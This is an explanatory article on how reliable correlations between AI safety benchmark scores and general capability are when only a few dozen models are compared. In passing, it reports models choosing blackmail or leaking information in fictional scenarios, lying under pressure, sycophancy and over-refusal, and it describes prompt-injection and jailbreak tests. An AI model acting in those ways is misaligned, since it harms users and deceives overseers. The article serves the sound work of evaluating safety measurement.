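# How reliable are correlations between AI safety scores and general capability when only a few dozen models are compared?

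## How safety–capability correlations are computed and used

A safety–capability correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that describes how closely AI models' scores on a safety benchmark follow their general ability. Near +1, the models that do best on exam questions, mathematics and reasoning also get the best safety scores, which gives researchers reason to suspect that the safety benchmark actually measures ability. Near zero, safety scores and ability are barely related. Below zero, more capable models tend to get worse safety scores. Researchers compute the correlation across the set of models they tested, called a model panel, and count each model as one observation. A panel rarely has more than a few dozen models.

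A few benchmark papers, such as the one that introduced the rule-following test RuLES, had already reported a correlation of this kind. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) then computed it for dozens of safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing*. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety gains.

### Scores, correlations and intervals

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them. The score is usually the share of items a model gets right, or the share of attacks it withstands. TruthfulQA, for example, has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and its multiple-choice score is the share of questions for which the model picks the true answer.

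The Pearson correlation r measures how well a straight line describes the relation between two scores. For n models with scores x and y,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

The Spearman correlation ρ is the same quantity computed on ranks: first, second, third and so on. It equals 1 whenever the two scores put the models in the same order, however curved the relation is. If no models tie, and dᵢ is the difference between a model's two ranks,

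ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared rank differences add up to 4, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

A different panel of models would have given a different correlation. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true correlation in 95% of repeated samples. The true correlation here is the one that would be found across an unlimited number of comparable models. This idea is slightly odd when the relevant models can be counted, but without something like it, the result can't be applied to the next model released.

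The bootstrap is one way to get such an interval. Analysts draw 26 models at random with replacement from a panel of 26, so that some appear two or three times and about 36% drop out, and then recompute the correlation. They repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

### The procedure in *Safetywashing*

Ren and colleagues start with a matrix B that has one row per model and one column per capability benchmark. Their main analysis uses 26 chat models, meaning models with extra training to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and 12 benchmarks. Among these are MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HellaSwag (everyday common sense). They standardize each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores does not dominate:

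zᵢⱼ = (Bᵢⱼ − meanⱼ) / sdⱼ

They then need one number per model. A plain average of the twelve columns would do, but they take the first principal component, the weighted sum along which the models differ most. With weights vⱼ whose squares add up to 1, the capability score of model i is

Cᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼ zᵢⱼ

In the NeurIPS version of the paper, Ren and colleagues derive the weights by computing the matrix of Spearman correlations between the capability benchmarks and taking its leading eigenvector as v. A benchmark that correlates more strongly with the others gets a larger weight. The matching eigenvalue λ, divided by the number of benchmarks, is the share of variance that the component explains. They prefer Spearman to Pearson at this step because a few outlying models can distort a Pearson correlation.

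For the chat models, the first principal component explains 70.8% of the variance in standardized scores on the twelve benchmarks. This figure mostly restates how strongly the benchmarks correlate with each other, which is 0.675 on average, so it adds little separate evidence about general ability. If every pair of benchmarks correlated at exactly 0.675, the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, λ, would be 1 + 11 × 0.675 ≈ 8.4, and the share of variance explained would be 8.4/12, or about 70%.

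The capability scores range from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B down to −7.56 for the smallest Qwen1.5 model, with a standard deviation of about 3. They are meaningful only within this panel, because adding or removing models shifts the column means and therefore every model's score.

In the last step, Ren and colleagues turn each safety benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model, and compute

safety–capability correlation = Spearman ρ between Cᵢ and Sᵢ across the panel

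where Sᵢ is the safety score of model i.

The 26 chat models come from eight developers. Alibaba supplied eight, all sizes of Qwen1.5, and Meta supplied five, so two companies made half the models. Mistral and TII, the Abu Dhabi institute behind the Falcon models, supplied three each; Google, 01.AI and DeepSeek supplied two each; and Databricks supplied one. Models from the same developer are not independent observations. Closed models are missing because some of the tests require the probabilities a model assigns to its words, which their owners mostly keep private. When the team placed GPT-4o on the scale using a smaller set of benchmarks, it scored clearly above every open model.

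### What Ren and colleagues found

All the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are now dated. The table gives five of these results for the 26 chat models and for a second panel of 27 base models, which have not had the chat models' extra training.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognizes everyday moral judgments | 82.2% | 70.3% |
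| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | It picks the truth over common misconceptions | 81.2% | 69.7% |
| MT-Bench | An AI judge rates its conversation highly | 78.7% | 64.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | It withstands human-written prompts meant to defeat its refusals | −31.4% | −79.2% |
| Sycophancy | It does not echo the user's opinion | −66.8% | −65.6% |

The percentages are ρ times 100, not shares of variance. In a panel of 26 models without ties, 81.2% means that the models' safety and capability ranks differ by a root-mean-square average of 4.6 places. With no correlation, the difference would be 10.6 places.

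Ren and colleagues use two comparisons to judge what counts as a high correlation. Scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests designed to measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. The capability benchmarks correlate with each other at 67.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. Ren and colleagues consider a safety benchmark with a correlation in that region not very distinct from a capability benchmark. They treat correlations below 40% as low but give no derivation for that threshold, and some results fall close to it on either side, such as 38.8% for the deontology part of ETHICS and 41.6% for the basic part of RuLES. They judge that around half of the safety benchmarks correlate highly with capability.

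They also write that the analysis generally does not change markedly with base models. That seems fair for the first three rows of the table, but not for human jailbreaks, where one correlation is weak (−31.4%) and the other is very strong (−79.2%).

Neither version of the paper gives confidence intervals for these correlations in its text or tables, although chance alone can change a correlation substantially when so few models are compared. In the required NeurIPS checklist, the team answers that the plots have error bars, but other researchers take their numbers from the tables.

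The preprint and the NeurIPS version allow a rough comparison. For NeurIPS, Ren and colleagues list 22 of the 26 chat models, leaving out both the highest and the lowest scorer, and use 14 capability benchmarks. The correlations for TruthfulQA (0.83), ETHICS (0.80) and sycophancy (−0.73) are all close to those in the preprint. The correlation for BBQ Ambiguous, a test of social bias, changes from −0.37 to +0.29. For the power-seeking score of MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games, it changes from −0.46 to +0.46. Because only the sign differs, a reversed scoring direction is a more likely explanation than the change of models.

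The correlation also depends on which capability benchmarks are used. ETHICS had a 61.8% correlation with a capability score built from only two mathematics benchmarks, and an 85.0% correlation with one built from seven benchmarks that the team groups as common sense. The team also dropped the capability benchmarks one at a time to see how much the models' capability scores changed, but they do not report dropping models one at a time.

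### Capability-adjusted scores

Researchers can also test whether a single model is safer than its capability predicts. They usually fit a line to the safety and capability scores of all the models in the panel, then subtract the model's predicted safety score from its actual one. The difference is the model's capability-adjusted safety score, which statisticians call a residual. For example, if the line is S = 50 + 4C, where S is the safety score and C is the capability score, a model with C = 2.5 has a predicted safety score of 60. If it actually scores 66, its capability-adjusted safety score is 66 − 60 = +6.

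Researchers can also use residuals to compare two benchmarks after adjusting both for capability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) rank their models on each of two scores and on capability, regress both sets of ranks on the capability ranks, and correlate the residuals, which gives a partial correlation. Their capability score is the plain average of standardized results on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. After this adjustment, safety on AgentHarm, which tests whether a model acting as an agent carries out harmful tasks, correlates at +0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks across 19 models. A bootstrap that resamples whole developers rather than individual models gives an interval from +0.17 to +0.97, so the link probably exists but could be weak or nearly perfect.

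### What depends on the numbers

Safety–capability correlations are used most directly to decide which benchmarks to keep. Ren and colleagues advise designers to report every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability and to aim for a low one. For calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, they recommend root-mean-square calibration error over the commonly used Brier score. Across chat models, the Brier score has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on MMLU, compared with 20.1% for root-mean-square calibration error.

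*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) uses the *Safetywashing* results as a filter, labeling nine of the benchmarks "safetywashing-proof". One of the nine is sycophancy, whose correlation with capability is −66.8%, about as strong as the correlation between two capability benchmarks but in the opposite direction. The label still makes some sense, because nobody can raise a sycophancy score just by training a more capable model of the same kind, but the benchmark is not independent of capability.

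The correlation also affects whether people believe a reported safety gain. Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for presenting results on BBQ Disambiguated as safety results for its Gemma models. That benchmark correlates at 76.8% with capability, so any more capable model would be expected to score better on it. Benchmark designers, in turn, cite low correlations as evidence that their benchmarks measure something other than capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of models' inclination towards unsafe actions, measures capability by ratings on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. It reports a Pearson correlation of about 0.10 between those ratings and safety, and concludes that capability is "largely decoupled" from safety. Ren and colleagues had classed the same voting site, then called Chatbot Arena, as a safety benchmark because it measures alignment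 with human preferences. They also classed GPQA as a safety benchmark in their preprint but as a capability benchmark in their NeurIPS version.

Researchers can also use correlations to test an explanation. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) covers ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, the success rate of attacks correlates at −0.47 with accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU, which would fit the explanation that better language ability makes models safer. The correlation shrinks to −0.03 when each model's and each language's average is subtracted. However, the subtraction also removes the overall differences between models, which a safety–capability correlation normally describes. The second figure therefore measures only whether a model is safer in the languages it handles unusually well.

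Reporting standards have been slower to cover the correlations. The checklist in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) calls for confidence intervals, standard errors or worst-case bounds on a benchmark's main metrics. A benchmark designer could meet this requirement and still report the correlation with capability without any estimate of its uncertainty.

Safety–capability correlations are also used to argue for where money and research time should go. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary posted on the forum LessWrong, urges safety researchers to concentrate on problems that do not correlate with capability, since more capable models will shrink the others anyway. A commenter, shash42, objected that the correlations describe how AI happened to develop and provide little information about the benchmarks themselves. Newer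 models tend to be more capable, and their developers may also have put more safety work into them, which would produce a correlation by itself. The commenter added that anyone who wanted a low correlation could get one by picking more models with strong safety training.

Replying for himself, adamk largely agreed. He wrote that the correlations depend on the capability benchmarks and the set of models, and that the team does not claim they will hold for more capable models or new safety techniques. He defended them as a practical starting point for identifying which safety problems will persist as models grow, and thought the method made most sense within one class of models, or even one family. Limiting the comparison in that way would leave only a handful of models in most panels.

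## What happened when researchers added models to a small panel

The most direct way to find out how much a correlation depends on the set of models is to recompute it after adding models. Researchers seldom publish both values, but Wang and colleagues did. They enlarged their panel several times and reported the early results that did not last alongside the later ones.

### The tests and the models

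Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether a developer choosing a model to run as an agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools, could use one safety benchmark in place of another. They ran four:

- R-Judge: the model reads 571 records of agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe.
- InjecAgent: the model works through 300 items in which an attacker has planted instructions in the data it reads, and scores well if it ignores them.
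- AgentHarm: the model receives 44 harmful tasks with several steps each, and scores well if it completes little of them.
- AgentDojo: this also tests resistance to planted instructions, but only five models have scores, too few for a useful correlation.

Most of the R-Judge results below use specificity, the share of safe records that the model correctly labels safe. A model that labels every record unsafe has a specificity of zero.

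The original panel had up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI made six of them; Meta, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen team made three each; DeepSeek and Amazon made two each; and Anthropic, Google and Cohere made one each. Some models gave no usable output on some tests, so only 18 have scores on all three of R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. For the capability score, Wang and colleagues gave every model the same 500 MMLU questions and 198 GPQA questions.

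In July 2026 the researchers added newer models, bringing the panel to 41 models from 12 developers. They ran most of the new models on only the two exams and two further safety tests that need no software tools. One is a misalignment test, in which a model makes 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where it could resort to blackmail or leak information. The other is a jailbreak test, which puts 50 forbidden requests into each of three published jailbreak templates. On all these tests, a higher score means a safer model.

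The table lists the correlations that Wang and colleagues computed on both a smaller and a larger panel. Two of these correlations compare safety scores with each other, not with capability, but panel size affects them in the same way.

| Correlation between | Smaller panel | Larger panel | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity and MMLU | +0.85 (9 models) | +0.16 (20 models) | not reported |
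| R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety | −0.64 (7 models) | +0.02 (18 models) | not reported |
| R-Judge specificity and misalignment safety, adjusted for capability | +0.41 (18 models) | +0.23 (25 models) | not reported |
| Capability and misalignment safety | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) | −0.25 to +0.78 |
| Capability and jailbreak safety | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) | −0.14 to +0.69 |

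### Two strong correlations that disappeared

With nine models, R-Judge specificity looked like a capability measure. Its correlation with MMLU was 0.85, higher than the 0.815 correlation between SAT and ACT math scores that *Safetywashing* uses for comparison. With 20 models, the correlation was 0.16, far below the 0.40 that *Safetywashing* treats as low. Someone using these standards would have rejected the benchmark based on nine models and recommended it based on 20.

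The lower correlation stayed between +0.04 and +0.32 when Wang and colleagues left out each developer's models in turn, so it does not depend on any one company. But it depends on how they score R-Judge. The benchmark's official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. F1 correlates at +0.76 with MMLU on the same 20 models. More capable models caught more of the unsafe records but were hardly better at recognizing the safe ones.

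The 0.85 correlation may also be based on somewhat different capability scores, because Wang and colleagues started with the exam results that developers publish and later replaced them with their own measurements.

The second result to disappear was an apparent trade-off between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety. Their correlation was −0.64 across seven models but +0.02 across 18. In the smaller panel, models that were better at recognizing safe behavior tended to complete more of the harmful tasks, which would be easy to explain if cautious models flagged and refused everything. No other way of scoring R-Judge restored the trade-off in the larger panel, though F1 came closest at −0.29.

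Wang and colleagues then drew random sets of seven from the 18 models. The correlation across all 18 is almost exactly zero, but a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Seven models drawn from an unlimited population in which the two scores were unrelated would also show a correlation that large about a quarter of the time.

Some sets of seven models from the published scores give more extreme correlations. The correlation is −0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo. It is +0.89 for o3-mini, Nova Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Large. The two sets have no model in common. Nobody would choose either set by accident, but a researcher who started with whichever seven models were cheap or familiar could easily get a correlation skewed part of the way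 towards one of these extremes.

The +0.02 correlation also depends heavily on which models are included. Leaving out one developer at a time gives values from −0.22 to +0.39, with the highest when Meta's three Llama models are removed. Leaving out Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3 Haiku instead gives a correlation of about +0.71 across the remaining 15 models. Those three models mislabeled most of the safe records as unsafe, yet had the three highest AgentHarm safety scores.

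Llama 3.1 8B is the clearest case, with the highest AgentHarm safety score (0.89) and the lowest specificity (0.04). AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a small model may score well partly because it is bad at the tasks. Whether such models belong in the comparison depends on what the benchmark should measure, and including or excluding them largely determines whether the two scores appear unrelated or closely related.

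Striking early correlations also tend to shrink when more models are added, even if nothing about the models has changed. Researchers notice these correlations because they are large, and in a small panel, large correlations are more likely to have been exaggerated by chance.

### Two changes that chance could explain

Across the original 21 models with capability scores, capability correlated at −0.44 with misalignment safety. More capable models tended to behave worse, but there were large exceptions. Mistral Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions, while o3-mini, which is more capable, did so in 1%. When more models were added, for a total of 40, the correlation weakened to −0.16.

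The evidence for any change in the correlation is thin, although it appears to have weakened as newer models arrived. The bootstrap interval runs from −0.85 to +0.09 for the smaller panel and from −0.54 to +0.22 for the larger one. Both include zero, and the second also includes −0.44. Comparing two intervals by eye is a poor test, so Wang and colleagues bootstrapped the change directly. They estimated it at +0.27, with an interval from −0.25 to +0.78, so the correlation could have risen a great deal, stayed the same or fallen somewhat.

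The 40-model estimate looks steady when any single model is removed, staying between −0.25 and −0.12. However, a different panel of 40 would differ in many models at once, so this range doesn't show how much the estimate would vary between panels.

The 40-model panel includes the 21 models that produced the −0.44, so its correlation of −0.16 is not an independent check. Wang and colleagues therefore also computed the correlation for the 19 new models alone, which was +0.07. On the same capability scale, the correlation for the original 21 models was −0.45. The gap between old and new models is 0.52, nearly twice the gap between the two panels. But correlations from groups of about 20 models are also noisy. If the models were independent and the true correlation were the same in both groups, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten.

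Wang and colleagues also planned the expansion in steps, after seeing earlier results. On July 7 they tried eight new models, six of which entered the misalignment comparison. Across those six, capability and misalignment safety correlated at +0.54. On July 9, knowing these results, they chose 17 more candidates. They predicted that the correlation across the whole panel would fall between −0.20 and +0.25 and that its interval would exclude −0.44.

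The estimate fell in the predicted range, but the interval still included −0.44. The prediction was also easier to meet than it sounds, because Wang and colleagues already had results for 27 of the 40 models. The correlation among the 13 new models added in the second step was +0.01. Wang and colleagues describe all of this as exploratory and note that nobody outside the team can verify when they wrote the predictions down.

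Capability correlated with jailbreak safety at +0.08 across 21 models and at +0.34 across 41. The interval for the second figure, +0.03 to +0.60, excludes zero, which is modest evidence that the correlation is positive. The evidence that it rose is much weaker, because Wang and colleagues estimate the change at +0.26, with an interval from −0.14 to +0.69 that includes zero. A correlation can differ detectably from zero without differing detectably from another correlation, so these results don't establish that a relation absent in the older models has now appeared.

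The mix of developers changed when the panel grew from nine developers to 12, which may explain the misalignment result. To test this, Wang and colleagues drew sets of 21 models from the enlarged panel, matching the number of models from each developer in the original panel. The median correlation was −0.17, and half of the sets had correlations between −0.27 and −0.08, so restoring the original mix does not usually reproduce the original correlation of −0.44.

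That is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, in which the developers' shares alone produced the change. Other versions remain possible because the matched sets still include newer models from the same companies. The procedure could also have drawn the original panel, so −0.44 is unusual but possible for a panel with this mix.

The remaining row of the table shows how a stopping rule can affect published results. After adjustment for capability, R-Judge specificity correlated at +0.41 with misalignment safety across the 18 models that had completed every test. Adding two original models that had missed other tests lowered this to +0.37, and adding five new ones lowered it to +0.23. Wang and colleagues had decided to stop if the correlation fell below 0.30, so they ran R-Judge on no further models. The rule saved effort on a result that was probably weak, but it also means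 that the last published figure is the one that happened to fall below the threshold. Testing more models might have raised the correlation again or lowered it to zero.

### A difference that held up

Wang and colleagues also found that capability correlated positively with task success but negatively with misalignment safety, and this pattern changed little when they changed the panel. They measured task success by testing 20 of the original models on 40 retail customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, with a simulated customer. Across these 20 models, capability correlated at +0.60 with task success and at −0.41 with misalignment safety. The difference between the unrounded correlations is 1.00, with a bootstrap interval from 0.49 to 1.48.

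The difference between capability's correlation with task success and its correlation with misalignment safety stays between 0.90 and 1.16 when any one model or developer is left out. Resampling whole developers gives an interval from 0.59 to 1.49. Wang and colleagues also drew random sets of ten models from the 20. Capability correlated more positively with task success than with misalignment safety in every set, and the difference was at least 0.5 in 97% of them.

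The main reason is its size. Dividing the width of a 95% interval by 3.92 gives a rough standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. This comes to about 0.25 for the difference and 0.24 for the single correlation of −0.44. The noise is nearly the same, but the difference is more than twice as large as the single correlation:

1.00 / 0.25 = 4.0 standard errors from zero

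0.44 / 0.24 ≈ 1.8 standard errors from zero

Both correlations also come from the same models, so the gap between them must come from the two outcomes or from noise in measuring them. When researchers compare −0.44 on one panel with −0.16 on another, the gap can come from differences in which models the panels include.

A difference half as large on the same kind of panel was less certain. The capability-adjusted correlation of R-Judge specificity with misalignment safety exceeded its correlation with task success by 0.50. Although both correlations used the same models, the interval for the difference ran from −0.07 to +1.14, which does not rule out zero.

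The stable result supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that, in this panel, capability correlates positively with task success but not with avoiding blackmail and leaks. It does not establish that more capable models are more prone to blackmail, since the correlation of −0.41 on its own could still be due to chance. All the checks also reuse the same 20 models and one run of τ²-bench per model. Wang and colleagues did not run τ²-bench on the newer models. If its correlation with capability had stayed at +0.60 while the misalignment correlation moved to −0.16, the difference would still have been large, at 0.76.

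A similar contrast appears in a test of honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) first pressures a model to state a falsehood, then asks it neutral questions about the same fact to establish what it believes. The accuracy score measures whether the model's beliefs are true, and the honesty score measures whether it avoids contradicting them. Across 27 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek families, the computing power used in training correlated at +0.88 with accuracy and at −0.65 with honesty.

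Training compute is only a proxy for capability, and 27 models from five families provide much less independent evidence than 27 unrelated models would. But a gap of about 1.5 between the correlations for two scores, based on the same models and test questions, is hard to attribute to the choice of panel alone. The −0.65 correlation is less certain, as any single correlation from a panel like this would be.

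### Older and newer models in other studies

Other researchers have compared older with newer models, though mostly without recomputing one safety–capability correlation as models were added to a panel. TruthfulQA is the clearest example of a reversal. According to *The MASK Benchmark*, larger models did worse in early tests because they repeated common misconceptions more often, but even larger models then reversed the trend. By the time of *Safetywashing*, TruthfulQA scores had a strong positive correlation with capability among both chat and base models, so chat training can't fully explain the reversal. A real change in the models seems more likely than an accident of which models were selected, but the comparison mixes larger size with later training data and newer training methods.

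The largest comparison of two model generations suggests more stability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks and dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings they considered unreliable. They then repeated their nine main analyses separately on the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released from October 2024 onward. The two groups share no models, so neither group's results depend on the other's models.

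Eight of the nine findings held in both halves. One of the eight is that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlate slightly more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other kinds of safety benchmark. Desai and colleagues measure this as the average absolute correlation with capability benchmarks minus the average absolute correlation with other safety benchmarks. The difference was +0.04 for the older models and +0.06 for the newer ones.

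The ninth finding concerned OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). Desai and colleagues had found that its rankings resemble those of other over-refusal tests more than those of capability tests. The estimates were almost identical in the two halves (−0.38 and −0.36), but with half as many models, the intervals no longer excluded zero. The researchers reasonably attribute this to lost statistical power.

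These results are reassuring about broad patterns but provide little evidence about any single benchmark. Each average covers many pairs of benchmarks, so rises and falls in individual correlations can cancel out. The +0.04 and +0.06 are also differences between two averages, so they would stay the same if both averages rose by the same amount. To hold up, most findings needed the right sign or a significant result in each half, but not a similar size. For example, the average correlation between refusal and over-refusal scores went from −0.51 in the older models to −0.30 in the newer ones, but the finding counts as holding up because both intervals lie below zero.

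*The Granularity Gap* (2026), at the other extreme, compares models from a single developer, measuring sycophancy in Google's Gemini models. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro models averaged 1.94 for sycophancy and the smaller Flash models 1.71, so the larger ones were worse. In generation 3.0, Pro averaged 1.46 and Flash 1.53. The paper presents this as a return to the normal pattern, in which more capable models are safer, and suggests that a change in training may be partly responsible, though it could not confirm this.

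Both differences are highly significant (p < 0.001) because they are based on roughly 6,500 scored observations. Those observations show fairly precisely how sycophantic these particular models were on this test, but they provide very little information about how sycophancy relates to capability in general, because each generation compares only two classes of model. A rank correlation across two points can only be +1 or −1, so even a slight reversal of their order moves it from one value to the other.

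A negative finding has held up better in a larger panel. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, 2026) compared 12 models on four benchmarks and found no evidence that agent-safety tests rank models in the same order. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.10. Wang and colleagues used three of the same benchmarks in their larger panel, where R-Judge specificity correlated at +0.30 with InjecAgent, and InjecAgent correlated at −0.33 with AgentHarm. Neither study provides evidence that a developer could safely substitute one of these benchmarks for another. The individual correlations are still too uncertain to show which pairs are unrelated and which conflict.

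### Why the cause of a change is hard to find

When researchers add models to a panel, several things usually change at once. The added models are more recent, often more capable, and from a different mix of developers. Every model's capability score also shifts, because the scores depend on which models are in the panel, and each added model brings its own random variation. A before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of these changes.

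Wang and colleagues could check some of the possible explanations for the misalignment result. Standardizing capability across the larger panel only changed the original correlation from −0.44 to −0.45, so the new scale is not responsible. The mix of developers does not explain the change by itself. A difference between model generations would fit the data, but so would chance. Telling them apart would require many more new models, ideally from the same developers and covering the same range of capability as the old ones.

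The random sets of seven isolate the effect of model selection much better. They all come from the same 18 models with the same recorded scores and differ only in which models they include, so neither newer training nor a new capability scale can explain why a quarter of them reach 0.5. Selection alone could have produced a trade-off like the one in the first seven models, although the draws cannot show that it did.

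## How the choice of models changes the answer

The random sets of seven in the last section came from one panel of 18 models and one pair of benchmarks. With larger collections of results, the same experiment can be run on many pairs. In these collections, the correlation depends on how many models are compared and what kind they are, and adding more models solves the problem of small numbers but not the problem of which kind are included.

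### Drawing models from larger collections

Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, collected results for more than 200 models on over 40 benchmarks. (The abstract gives "over 50", but the 2025 version, *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, gives over 40.) Most of these benchmarks measure capability, but the choice of models affects a safety–capability correlation in the same way as a correlation between two capability benchmarks.

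The correlations here are mainly Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. When only a few models were drawn, the standard deviation of the correlations approached 0.25. For Chatbot Arena and the conversation test MT-Bench, tau ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models were used. A tau of 0.65 means the two benchmarks order about one pair of models in six differently, and 0.99 means about one pair in 200.

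Sets of models with neighboring ranks gave lower correlations than random sets of the same size, and the gap was widest for small sets. Tau was just below 0.5 among the weakest models, below 0.2 in the middle and around 0.3 at the top. The weakest models also had the most widely spread scores, which probably explains part of their higher tau. It doesn't explain why tau was higher at the top than in the middle.

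Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models, preferably more, drawn at random from the full range of sizes, architectures and training methods. They also suggest reporting the correlation separately for groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighboring models, because two benchmarks can agree well overall and still disagree about the best three. Ten models is a low minimum for safety work, since the strong correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU was based on nine models and disappeared with 20.

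Some comparisons use even fewer models. The research group Epoch AI publishes a table of correlations between benchmarks that includes a pair if at least five models have scores on both. The median rank correlation in the table is 0.73. With five models and no ties, Spearman's ρ can only change in steps of 0.1, and swapping two neighboring models is enough to move it one step. The median over many pairs is steadier, but the correlation for any one pair may be based on only five models.

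Epoch AI warns that correlations between benchmarks depend on the range of models compared. METR's time-horizon test, which measures how long a task AI can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its correlations with other benchmarks may be lower for that reason alone.

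Comparing more models does not help if the selection is skewed. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) studied 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Across all of them, scores on MATH (competition mathematics) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories) correlated at about +0.5. Across the 188 of these with public scores for each subtask, the correlation was −0.64. Well-known models are overrepresented in that group.

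The bootstrap interval for the 188 models ran from −0.71 to −0.54, far from the value for the full collection. A bootstrap resamples only the models in the panel, so it cannot correct for how they were chosen. Sha and Zhao attribute most of the reversal to model size, but that explanation is incomplete, because after they adjusted for the number of parameters, the correlation was still −0.63 in the smaller group and +0.32 across the 3,502 models of known size.

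Some correlations depend much less on the choice of models. BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, correlated at between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven subgroups that Sha and Zhao tried. Two benchmarks that measure nearly the same thing will correlate strongly across almost any set of models. Safety–capability correlations are usually weaker, so they can vary more from one set to another.

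### Narrowing the range of capability

Part of this sensitivity is predictable. If safety scores follow a straight line in capability, with the same scatter around the line at every level, the correlation will be weaker in a panel with a narrower spread of capability. Differences in capability then produce less variation in safety scores, while the scatter stays the same. Statisticians call this range restriction.

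To get the size of the effect, set the standard deviations of both scores in the original panel to 1. If their correlation is r, capability accounts for r² of the variance in safety and scatter accounts for 1 − r². Now choose a panel in which the spread of capability is u times the original. The variance due to capability becomes r²u², the scatter stays at 1 − r², and the new correlation is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

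For r = 0.7 and half the original spread, u = 0.5:

r′ = 0.35 / √(0.51 + 0.1225) = 0.35 / 0.795 ≈ 0.44

The table gives the expected correlation for other starting values. A spread of 2 means the new panel is twice as varied as the original.

| Spread relative to the original (u) | r = 0.4 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
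| 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

Researchers in other fields have mistaken the effect of a restricted range for a real finding. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Correlation in restricted ranges of data*, discuss a study of 150 diabetic patients in which waist size and body mass index correlated at 0.85. The correlation was weak or absent among patients with an index between 25 and 35, and the researchers concluded that measuring the waist was especially important for these patients. Bland and Altman split a different group of people into bands of body mass index and found a lower correlation in every band than in the whole group. They attribute this to the restricted range and expect the fitted line to be the same in each band, apart from random variation.

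A panel made up only of frontier models, the most capable ones available, covers a narrow range of capability. The 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* have capability scores with a standard deviation of about 3. If a safety benchmark correlated at 0.7 with capability across those models, it would be expected to correlate at 0.44 across a panel with a standard deviation of 1.5, even though neither the benchmark nor the way safety depends on capability had changed. *Safetywashing* calls correlations below 0.40 low, so by its standards the benchmark would go from resembling a typical capability benchmark to having a nearly low correlation.

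A low correlation among frontier models is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark measures something other than capability. It does mean that capability is little help in predicting which of those models is safer, which may be what matters to someone choosing between them. Predicting whether the next, much stronger generation will score better requires the slope of the line, which is how many points of safety go with each point of capability. Unlike the correlation, the slope does not shrink when the models span a narrower range of capability, as long as the relation is linear and capability is measured well.

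Fixed thresholds are hard to defend for the same reason. Ren and colleagues compare their correlations with the average correlation between capability benchmarks and with the SAT and ACT. The first comparison is fairer because the capability correlations come from the same models and would also shrink if the range of models were narrower. Perlitz and colleagues similarly recommend judging a benchmark's correlation with a reference against other benchmarks' correlations with that reference.

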